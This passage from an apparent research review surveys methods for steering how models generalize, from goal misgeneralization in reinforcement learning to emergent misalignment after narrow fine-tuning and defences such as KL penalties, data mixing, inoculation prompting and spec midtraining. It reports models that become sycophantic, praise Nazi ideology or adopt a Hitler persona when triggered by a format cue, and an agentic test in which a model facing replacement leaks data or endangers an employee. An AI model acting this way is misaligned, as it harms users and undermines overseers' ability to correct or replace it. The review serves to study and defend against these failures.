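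They tested both uses on three tasks. The first was to detect cropland in satellite images, with training labels from Iowa, Missouri and Illinois and a test in Indiana and Kentucky. The extra information was coordinates and vegetation measurements. The second was to classify land cover, with training data from outside Africa, a test in Africa, and climate data as the extra information. The third was to predict the gender label of celebrities in photographs, with training on people without hats and a test on people with hats. The extra information was seven other attributes, such as makeup. The table gives accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, in percent.

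| Use of the extra information | Cropland | Land cover | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 / 90.3 | 75.9 / 58.3 | 90.5 / 72.6 |
| As an input | 95.3 / 84.2 | 76.6 / 54.8 | 92.4 / 77.4 |
| As a target in pretraining | 95.1 / 91.6 | 72.5 / 61.0 | 94.0 / 77.7 |
| In-N-Out | 95.5 / 91.9 | 77.4 / 61.5 | 93.4 / 79.4 |

On both satellite tasks, using the extra information as an input helped in familiar regions but hurt in new ones. The celebrity photographs were an exception, probably because the attributes are equally informative about people with and without hats. For cropland, the harm came from the coordinates, which let the model interpolate between known places but weren't useful in new ones. When the vegetation measurements were the only extra inputs, accuracy in the new states was 1.5 points higher than without any extra information.

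The paper's In-N-Out method combines the two uses of z. Developers first use a model that takes z as an input to label additional images from familiar regions. They then use those labels to fine-tune a second network that was pretrained to predict z. That network benefits from z where z is reliable, without depending on it elsewhere.

The models in these experiments were trained on the auxiliary task before the main task, so the results do not show that co-training would have worked as well. The pretraining also included unlabelled data from the new regions. In a smaller comparison on land cover, pretraining on familiar regions alone gave 57.7% accuracy in Africa, and adding African data raised this to 59.8%. A developer can include such data only after finding out where the model will have to generalize.

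### An auxiliary effect visible only on unfamiliar data

A recent chemistry study repeats part of this pattern with a different kind of auxiliary target. In *Physics-Aware Auxiliary Losses Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization of a GNN Synthesizability Filter*, Bisht and Agarwal (2026) trained networks to predict whether a molecule would be easy to make. Programs that design new drugs often propose molecules that no chemist could produce, so they need such a filter. One auxiliary loss trained the network to predict an index of the molecule's structural complexity. The other penalized it for confidently calling a molecule easy to make when its atoms were under a lot of physical strain.

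The measure was AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random easy molecule above a random hard one. On a random split of familiar molecules, networks with and without the auxiliary losses scored within 0.002 of each other. The researchers then trained networks on drug-like molecules and tested them on natural products, which tend to be more complex. Mean AUC was 0.9774 for the baseline and 0.9840 with both auxiliary losses, a gain of 0.0066 (95% interval 0.0038 to 0.0093). AUC improved on all five random seeds, and the mean gain closed about 29% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

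This result fits the idea that an auxiliary task can change generalization without changing accuracy on familiar data, but it is weak evidence about whether the networks learned the intended rule. The labels came from SAScore, a formula that includes a penalty for complexity, so learning to predict complexity taught the networks part of that formula. Their better agreement with SAScore on natural products therefore does not show that they predicted real synthetic difficulty better. SCScore, a separate learned measure of how hard molecules are to make, agreed only weakly with the same labels (AUC 0.656).

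In an earlier run with a single seed, the strain loss alone lowered AUC by 0.0125 and only the combination helped. When Bisht and Agarwal used five seeds and controlled the networks' starting parameters, each loss helped on average.

### Agents that ignore the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. It can learn a proxy goal, which earns as much reward as the intended goal during training. *Goal misgeneralization* happens when such an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In an ordinary failure, the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

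In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles and enemies, so it had kept its skills.

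They define goal misgeneralization by comparing whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed set of reactions without a goal. If the goal explanation fits better but the agent earns little reward, its goal has misgeneralized. They did not formally define how low the reward has to be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

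Even in this simple game, the proxy was hard to identify exactly. The agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall where the coin usually stood. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, so a developer who inspected only the critic would have targeted the wrong proxy.

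Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, placing it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins throughout the level. In a maze experiment, however, an agent that had to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area. In all these cases, the researchers added disambiguating examples of the main task, not a separate auxiliary task.

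Shah and colleagues also describe an agent trained with an auxiliary task. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. It received no reward for following the partner, but an auxiliary loss trained it to predict the partner's position. When the researchers introduced a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent might have learned to follow its partner without the auxiliary loss, because following worked well in training. A comparison with agents trained without that loss would show how much it contributed. Even so, an auxiliary task is obviously risky if it makes an agent track something that a proxy goal depends on.

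### Finding the rare levels that matter

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when disambiguating levels are much rarer than the 2% in the CoinRun results. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and the proxy fails in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may return such an agent.

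Their alternative is to minimize the agent's worst *regret*, the difference between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the agent gets. An adversary looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores cheese that isn't in the corner, the adversary can choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, which raises the loss from 0.001 to as much as 1. Regret works better than low reward because an adversary looking for low reward could choose unsolvable mazes, where regret is zero.

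Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent comes within ε of the best reward under any mixture of the available levels. The basic version assumes that the agent can see the whole level and that the adversary always finds the highest regret. The guarantee weakens only gradually if the adversary is less capable.

They then trained agents in three small maze games, with disambiguating levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels. In two of the games, ordinary training needed about 10% before agents reliably pursued the intended goal, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not enough in every game. The third game needed about 1%. In a maze where cheese usually lay in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The most flexible method, which also edited promising levels to make similar ones,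 was robust in all three games at every nonzero percentage tested, provided it was given the best possible reward for each level.

Without that knowledge, the method had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's past attempts. It did worse than ordinary training in a game where agents collect keys to open chests. In training, chests outnumbered keys, so collecting every key was a good proxy. In the disambiguating levels, chests were scarce and agents rarely did well by chance. The method therefore underestimated the possible reward and gave these levels low priority.

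This approach does not require anyone to specify the proxy, which makes it attractive for cases that developers have not foreseen. But the adversary must be able to find or create levels where the proxy fails, and the reward in those levels must be correct. When the training set contained no such levels, the method worked only if its edits could create them.

### Learning several rules and choosing one

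Auxiliary tasks are meant to make a network learn the intended rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) instead trains one network to learn several rules and chooses between them afterwards. The network has a shared body and two or more output layers, called heads. All heads must answer correctly on the labelled data, but their answers on a separate set of unlabelled examples must be statistically independent of one another.

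The heads' answers should be independent, meaning that knowing one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Requiring only that the heads disagree would not work, because if one head classified unlabelled birds by the background, the other could give the opposite answer every time, and both would still rely on the background. In the best case, independence leads one head to classify by the bird and the other by the background. The researchers then label a few pictures on which the heads disagree and keep the more accurate head.

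To test the method, the researchers removed every mismatched picture from the labelled part of Waterbirds, so the proxy fit that data perfectly. The unlabelled part still included mismatches. With two heads and 16 labels, worst-group accuracy was 82.4%. When the researchers trained two separate networks without the independence requirement and chose between them in the same way, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. The labels therefore helped only because one head had already learned a good rule. With four labels, the method beat two alternatives that had 128.

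This is a harder case than the one Tu and colleagues studied, because the labelled data contained no counterexamples. The method worked less well on the standard version of the celebrity photographs. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT, when the researchers used group labels to tune both methods. When they tuned by average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% while the new method stayed at 55.0%.

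With this approach, a developer who has unlabelled photographs from the places where the model will be used does not have to guess which auxiliary task will favour the intended rule. She can look at the photographs on which the heads disagree to see which question she needs to answer. But if the proxy also holds in the unlabelled photographs, training on them will not push the heads to separate the bird from its background.

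### Who knew the proxy

In the experiments with challenge sets, groups and games, researchers knew the proxy before training began. They wrote HANS because they knew about word overlap, and they made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The satellite and chemistry studies needed less specific knowledge, but researchers still decided in advance which places or molecules would count as unfamiliar. None of these experiments measured how well an auxiliary task works against a proxy that nobody has identified.

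The methods require different amounts of knowledge. Tu and colleagues used general-purpose datasets. Reconstruction needs no description of the proxy, though it gave better results when group labels guided model selection. Regret-based training needs access to situations where the proxy fails and a correct reward in those situations. Diversify and Disambiguate needs unlabelled examples of such situations and someone who can label a few of them. A developer may be able to meet these requirements without identifying the proxy, but only if they have access to the relevant situations before deployment.

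Shah and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty with making training data more diverse, because many features of the world stay the same throughout training. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant could have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where she prefers. The two goals would lead to different actions once she wanted to meet by video call, but to include that situation in the training data, a developer would have had to think of it before the pandemic.

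## Adding aligned examples to limit the side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of flawed examples can cause broad harmful behaviour, which is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning. The model learned to write insecure code in more than 80% of held-out tasks. In conversations unrelated to code, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, the figure was about 50%.

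The insecure-code examples fit at least two rules: write bad code when asked for code, or be harmful in general. A disambiguating example pairs a question unrelated to code with a well-behaved answer, which fits only the first rule. A developer can easily write a few hundred of these examples, but they can't cover every situation in which the model might misbehave, so they have to influence its behaviour in situations they leave out.

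Stopping training early or changing the learning rate does not seem to be enough to prevent the side effects. Betley and colleagues tested a model every ten steps during training and found no sign that stopping early would preserve what it learned about coding while avoiding the side effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of the 29 learning-rate schedules tried on one model and dataset improved broad alignment without raising the training loss.

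### Two lessons with unwanted side effects

*Selective Generalization* (July 2025) tested the effects of a small amount of *stand-in alignment data*, which are well-behaved examples that do not cover the situations where misbehaviour might appear. These examples made up less than a quarter of the training data in both main experiments.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. They wanted it to give bad advice on medical questions and behave well on everything else. This is a convenient test of whether fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in one domain without changing it in others. The stand-in data were about 300 helpful, harmless and honest replies. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The original Qwen3-8B never scored below 80, so the researchers counted any answer below 80 as misaligned.

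The second experiment is closer to an ordinary developer's problem. A small Gemma model (about two billion parameters) learned to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked for the answer. In others, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the assistant to confirm it. The data therefore fit both the intended behaviour (check the answer and confirm it if correct) and a proxy (agree with the user).

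Training improved the model's mathematics, including on remainders, which the data never mentioned explicitly. It also made the model sycophantic. The model confirmed wrong answers about divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The effect was largest in mathematics. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, so it was agreeing with claims it could have corrected. The stand-in data showed the assistant correcting users who were wrong about capital cities.

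### Seven methods

The study compared seven ways of limiting the side effects.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Mixing | Train on the stand-in data along with the task data, sometimes with extra weight |
| KL penalty | Penalize changes in the model's output probabilities on the stand-in data |
| Representation penalty | Penalize changes in the hidden layers' activity on the stand-in data |
| Gradient projection | Remove the part of each task gradient that lies along the stand-in data's gradient |
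| Direct preference optimization | Train the model to prefer the better of two replies to each stand-in prompt |
| O-LoRA | Train separate adapters on the task and the stand-in data, and keep them from overlapping |
| Safe LoRA | Adjust the task adapter using the weight changes from the model's earlier alignment training |

Most of these methods have a setting for how strongly they protect alignment. The researchers trained models at several settings and plotted each model's performance on the task against its alignment elsewhere, which gives a trade-off curve for each method. With every method, improving one meant losing some of the other.

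Simply mixing in the stand-in examples did not prevent the misbehaviour. The models learned to do well on those examples without becoming better behaved in general. Weighting the examples heavily enough could prevent misalignment, but the models then did worse on the task and generalized its skills less well. The KL penalty gave a better trade-off than the more sophisticated methods. This ranking is more certain for the medical model, where results varied little between runs, than for the sycophancy model, where they varied a lot and the 95% confidence intervals were wide.

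### Why the penalty and mixing differ

Mixing, with a weight λ on the stand-in data, minimizes

L = L_task + λ · L_stand-in

where the second term is low when the model gives a high probability to the exact replies in the stand-in data. The KL penalty uses the same prompts but compares the fine-tuned model with the original:

L = L_task + β · KL(fine-tuned ‖ original)

For each prompt, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over possible replies of p · ln(p / q), where p is the reply's probability under the fine-tuned model and q is its probability under the original. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability.

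Suppose the original model has two harmless replies to a prompt and gives reply A 20% of the time and reply B 80% of the time. The stand-in data contain only A. If fine-tuning doesn't change these probabilities, the stand-in loss is -ln 0.2, or 1.61, and the KL penalty is 0. If the model instead learns to give A every time, the stand-in loss falls to 0 and the KL penalty rises to 1.61. Mixing in the stand-in data therefore pushes the model towards the dataset's wording even when its replies were already harmless, whereas the KL penalty discourages this change.

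One of the study's researchers similarly explained in a public discussion of the results that other models or people had written the stand-in replies, so mixing them in taught the model the patterns of the dataset they came from. The researcher added that some of the replies were not examples of especially good behavior, because the dataset consisted of comparisons in which a reply only had to be better than its alternative.

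If the replies had been sampled from the original model, mixing them in would also have pulled the fine-tuned model back toward the original. The average loss on those replies would be a constant plus KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), which is the same divergence in the other direction. But a single sampled reply contains less information about a model than the model's full set of probabilities.

An experiment with misaligned teachers suggests that this difference matters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained an aligned "student" model to imitate a misaligned "teacher" on harmless prompts. Students trained on the teacher's written replies gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 71.5% for students trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. The teacher's rate was 83.3%, and the original model's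 was 6.7%. A KL penalty in effect makes the original, aligned model the teacher, so it may preserve more of that model's character than training on its written replies to the same few hundred prompts.

### Protection fades with distance

In the sycophancy experiment, only stand-in data about divisors protected the model on questions about divisors, while the corrections about capital cities did not. More generally, the researchers observed that stand-in data seemed to work best on topics close to those it covered, though they describe some of this evidence as anecdotal.

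The researchers built a toy problem to study the pattern. Each input combined a point in a square with a trigger word from one of seven categories of 15 words each, and the model had to name the right colour (orange, blue or green). After training, a small Gemma model answered perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a single category, words for positive emotions, with the colours changed. It learned the new colours, but its accuracy on every other category dropped to zero, although the rule for those categories had not changed.

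Adding one word from another category, with its original colours, taught the model about that word and little else. Adding five words from the same category raised accuracy on the rest of that category and on some categories not in the extra data. A few varied examples can affect how the model handles cases they don't cover, whereas a single example is easy to memorize.

Askin and colleagues saw a related effect when they changed the prompts used to train a student to imitate its teacher. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities reached the 71.5% rate above with 1,200 varied prompts per pass through the data, but only 31.8% with 7,500 mathematics problems. The larger number of prompts did not make up for how little the mathematics problems revealed about the differences between teacher and student.

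### A study in which mixing worked

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) view mixing more favourably in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Their work is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model and want to prevent broad misalignment without blocking what the customer is trying to teach. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four flawed datasets (insecure code and harmful advice on law, medicine and security) and added 5% ordinary, harmless instruction data.

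They also devised a way to choose those data. For each candidate example, they measured the loss of the aligned model and the average loss of several models that they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets. The score is

s = (L_misaligned - L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where ε is a small number that stops very low losses from dominating. A reply with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. High scores mark replies that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give, so training on them pushes against misalignment. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the researchers filtered those out.

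The table shows percentages averaged over the four datasets. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training domain | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Mixing, random examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
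| Mixing, selected examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The persona-vector method adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards, so that training does less to make the model itself evil. This method reduced emergent misalignment the most, but like the KL penalty, it also weakened the narrow behavior that fine-tuning was meant to teach, which mixing in aligned examples did not. Each figure averages only four training runs, one per dataset, so small differences between the best methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

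Kaczér and colleagues calculated their KL penalty on the flawed training data, where it directly opposes what the model is being trained to learn. On an artificial algebra task in which familiar operators swapped meanings, the penalty stopped the model from learning. Accuracy on the three altered versions stayed at 0% to 1%, compared with 30% to 38% under ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty did not prevent learning on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. *Selective Generalization* instead calculated its penalty on separate stand-in data, which leaves the model freer to change on the task itself.

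Diversity is a better explanation than quantity for why mixing worked here and failed in the earlier study. Kaczér and colleagues drew on requests from a wide range of domains, while the earlier stand-in set had only 221 distinct examples, some of doubtful quality. When the earlier researchers mixed in a more varied safety dataset instead, their results improved too. The amount of added data cannot explain the difference, because five percent of the 5,400 training examples is 270, slightly fewer than the 300 or so for the medical model. Kaczér and colleagues' examples were also closer to the test, since varied everyday requests resemble the general questions used to measure misalignment more than corrections about capital cities resemble sums.

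The two studies also used different thresholds for misalignment. An answer that scored 60 counted as misaligned in the first study but acceptable in the second, so mild misbehaviour that remained after mixing would show up only in the first. Random mixing worked least well on the medical data, which came from the same source in both studies. It cut misaligned answers from 19.8% to 4.4%, while the KL penalty cut them to 1.6%. The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

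Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing in replies written by the original model, which should help if unfamiliar wording is the main problem with mixing. These replies made the fine-tuned models more coherent than randomly chosen examples did, but misalignment stayed about the same, at 1.9% on average and 4.9% on the medical data. So unfamiliar wording explains at most part of why mixing can fail.

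Some of the benefit of mixing may come from variety alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity even on unrelated text, so much that an observer can often work out the training topic from the shift. The paper attributes this to overfitting on what the training examples have in common. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text removed most of the shift, though the model sometimes learned its target less well. But variety doesn't explain all of the benefit, because the examples Kaczér and colleagues selected did better than random ones from the same collection.

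### When the wanted lesson should spread

In the medical and insecure-code experiments, the ideal model confines what it learned to the training domain, so a method that blocks all generalization looks good. Riché, Tan and colleagues object in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) that developers rarely want to block all generalization. Their training data combine a trait that should spread with one that should not. In one case, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French on every topic without becoming misaligned.

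Riché and colleagues tested nine such combinations on models from several families. Of the four existing methods they compared, the KL penalty, calculated on neutral data, had the worst overall trade-off, even though they used its best strength for each case. The penalty discourages any change in the model's behaviour on neutral prompts, including answering them in French. They did not test mixing.

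The sycophancy experiment is partial evidence against the objection, since the researchers wanted the mathematics to generalize and the KL penalty still did well. But a model can learn to calculate remainders without changing its answers about capital cities, so the penalty would not have interfered much with that learning. Whether a developer should use a KL penalty depends on whether learning the wanted behavior would also change the model's answers to the stand-in prompts.

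A KL penalty may also protect a model only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained with the penalty became broadly misaligned after a little further training without it.

### Where misalignment spreads

A developer who can add only a few hundred aligned examples has to choose what they cover. Askin and colleagues studied where misalignment spreads by separating a prompt's *domain* (its topic) from its *task* (what the user wants done). They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned each model on harmful replies from one combination and tested it on all twelve.

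Misalignment spread more readily across domains than across tasks. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring was likely to misbehave when tutoring about finance or sport, but less likely to when asked for a summary or critique. Training on advice strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, perhaps because both kinds of reply can tell the user what to do. The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial dataset where they controlled how similar the domains and tasks were.

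Misalignment also varied between prompts within each combination. A question about a risky investment leaves room for plausible but harmful advice, while a request to summarize a passage of mathematics leaves very little. A language model rated prompts by how much room they left for such answers, and the higher-rated prompts drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. In the artificial dataset, misalignment also spread further on tasks that the original model had learned well, possibly because the model handled those tasks the same way in every domain.

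These results suggest that, when choosing aligned examples, covering many kinds of request, including open-ended ones, matters more than covering many topics. This is an inference, because Askin and colleagues did not mix aligned examples into the harmful training. They instead tried to repair the models afterwards by fine-tuning them on aligned replies from a single combination. Almost any combination brought misalignment on a broad set of questions close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

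This seems to contradict the finding that only stand-in data about divisors protected the model on divisors. One difference is that the repair took place after the harmful training had ended, so that training was no longer counteracting it. The repaired models had also been through extensive safety training, which covers harmful advice more thoroughly than agreement with a wrong sum. Quick repairs can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of the effect came from a difference in reply length. After the researchers matched the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

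### Changing the prompts instead of adding data

The main alternative to aligned examples is *inoculation prompting*, which two groups proposed in October 2025. Developers leave the flawed replies as they are but add an instruction that asks for the flaw, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Betley and colleagues had already seen something similar. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, the same code did not cause comparable misalignment on their standard questions.

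*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. If every training prompt includes the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model still learns to write in capitals but answers in English once the instruction is removed.

The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the replies less surprising to the model. A model that already expects Spanish has a low loss on Spanish words, so training should do little to change its general tendency to use Spanish. The instruction has to describe the trait for this to work. For insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice or subtle errors reduced emergent misalignment, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

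Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper whose title also begins with *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to an adapted version of the greatest-common-divisor data. Most instructions to treat the user's answer as correct made the model less sycophantic on divisors and on other tasks, usually with a small loss of accuracy on divisors and a gain on remainders. The method needed no corrections about capital cities or anything else. However, it was sensitive to wording, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

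The results also depend on the model. Kaczér and colleagues found that an instruction to be evil worked well in a model with 32 billion parameters. In their smaller model, it lowered misalignment only from 18.8% to 11.5% on average, far less than mixing did.

An inoculation prompt cannot help with a trait that the model refuses to show or is not yet capable of. Riché and colleagues therefore replace the prompt with an adapter trained on separate examples of the unwanted trait, which is an unusual use of auxiliary data. They attach the adapter while the model learns the main task, then discard it. The adapters suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request, where an inoculation prompt had failed. Across all nine combinations, the adapters' trade-offs looked better than those of the other methods, but the confidence intervals were too wide to say by how much.

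### Misbehaviour that standard questions miss

All these defences look better on general questions than on questions that resemble the flawed training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful chat data in various proportions. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles code.

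| Share of insecure code | Misaligned, usual format | Misaligned, as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |

The aligned examples taught the model to behave well in conversations that resembled them. They did not keep it from learning broader misbehavior from the insecure code, since its answers in Python format were harmful in ways that did not appear in the training data. Diluting the bad data also did little to make these answers less harmful, and some misalignment remained in models whose training data was only 5% insecure code.

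Aligned examples that closely resemble the flawed ones do not solve the problem either. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Because only the poisonous recipes contained fish, the model could use fish as a cue for misaligned behavior.

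Fine-tuning on aligned data afterwards did better. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions in the Python format, though that was still about ten times the rate in the usual format.

An inoculation prompt can itself trigger the behavior it was meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a small dataset that leads it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a prompt asks for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the trained models gave his name as their own in 31% of replies in that format. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models almost never did so without that instruction at test time. Restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some models, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered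 the persona, at lower but still substantial rates.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production, where models learn by reinforcement from their own attempts and reason before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tried to approximate both conditions. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written, it gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time under the original instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. It no longer gave any under instructions with similar wording. A second model showed a similar improvement, but a third did not. With both mixing and inoculation, developers have to test the model on unrelated questions made to resemble the training data to find out whether what it learned stayed narrow.

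## Teaching a model the reasons before the demonstrations

The aligned examples in the previous section show a model how to behave, but the same behaviour usually fits several principles. Developers can try to control which one the model learns by first midtraining it on thousands of synthetic memos, news articles and forum posts that describe the intended principle. They then fine-tune it on *demonstrations*, conversations in which an assistant behaves as intended.

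The documents are auxiliary data because developers don't need the model to write about its own principles. A document can state why the assistant in the demonstrations acts as it does, whereas ear labels can at best encourage a network to look at a wolf's shape. Documents can also cover situations that developers cannot stage. It is unclear whether a model that has read the explanation will apply it to what it learns later.

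### Two explanations for the same cheeses

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this with preferences about cheese. A model spec, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describes how a developer wants its model to behave. The researchers wrote two specs with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They midtrained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations that expressed the cheese preferences.

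The examples that could distinguish the two values came from subjects other than cheese. The first model preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations could not have produced this difference, because they were the same for both models and fit both values. Models trained on the documents and then only on general conversations showed their spec's value less strongly than models trained on the documents and then the cheese conversations. The results are averages over four training seeds.

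Documents could produce such a result in two ways. A large amount of text in favour of American products might simply make a model more pro-American, whatever it trains on next. Or the documents might change what the model learns from the cheeses, which is the effect the method promises. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* separates the two with an interaction score:

I = T(both) - T(documents only) - T(cheeses only) + T(neither)

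where T is how strongly a model shows the value after each kind of training. Suppose a model gives pro-America answers 40% of the time with neither stage, 45% with only the cheeses and 60% with only the documents. If the effects merely add up, both stages together give 65%. If they give 75%, I is 10 points.

The paper repeated the experiment on six models with both values. The score was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama's score was 16 points for the pro-America value, with no sign of an effect for affordability. Mistral's Nemo had a score of 20 points for affordability and about one for the pro-America value.

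A score can be positive even when the conversations weaken the value. OLMo scored 9 points on the pro-America value, but the cheese conversations made both versions of the model less pro-American. The score was positive only because the midtrained version fell less than the version that had not read the documents. The replication used one training run per condition and relied on some reconstructed data and scoring, so it may understate the method's effect. Still, it suggests that the effect is real but depends heavily on the model and the value.

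### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem called agentic misalignment. In this test, a model works as an email agent for a fictional company, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. Their spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Each demonstration was a single question and answer, so the agent test was very different from the demonstrations.

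Li and colleagues based their main baseline on the supervised stage of *deliberative alignment*, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a strong reasoning model receives each prompt with the relevant safety policies and writes its reasoning and an answer. Developers then fine-tune another model to produce that reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. This second model also learns reasons, but only as they come up in particular cases.

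The table shows how often models took a harmful action, according to Li and colleagues and to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which repeated the measurement on the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning (deliberative alignment) | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
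| Midtraining, then demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The second set of measurements largely confirms the first. On Qwen2.5, midtraining removed most of the misbehaviour that the baseline left. On Qwen3, the baseline already worked well, and midtraining was only about three points better when re-measured. Li and colleagues report that midtraining without demonstrations also did much worse than midtraining with them.

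Midtraining also reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5, midtrained models matched models without midtraining using about a fortieth of the demonstrations. On Qwen3, they needed about a sixtieth when the demonstrations left out the reasoning and a tenth when they included it. These fractions don't count the documents, which also have to be written and trained on.

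At the largest volumes, Qwen3 models trained on demonstrations with reasoning caught up with the midtrained ones, and both almost never misbehaved. Midtraining may therefore add little for a developer who has plenty of such demonstrations. But the test could not measure a difference between the two once both misbehavior rates were close to zero, and each point on these curves comes from a single training run. Midtraining followed by demonstrations without reasoning beat demonstrations with reasoning on both models, which is more useful to a developer who does not want to train on written reasoning, perhaps because she relies on it to monitor the model.

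### Rules, reasons and more rules

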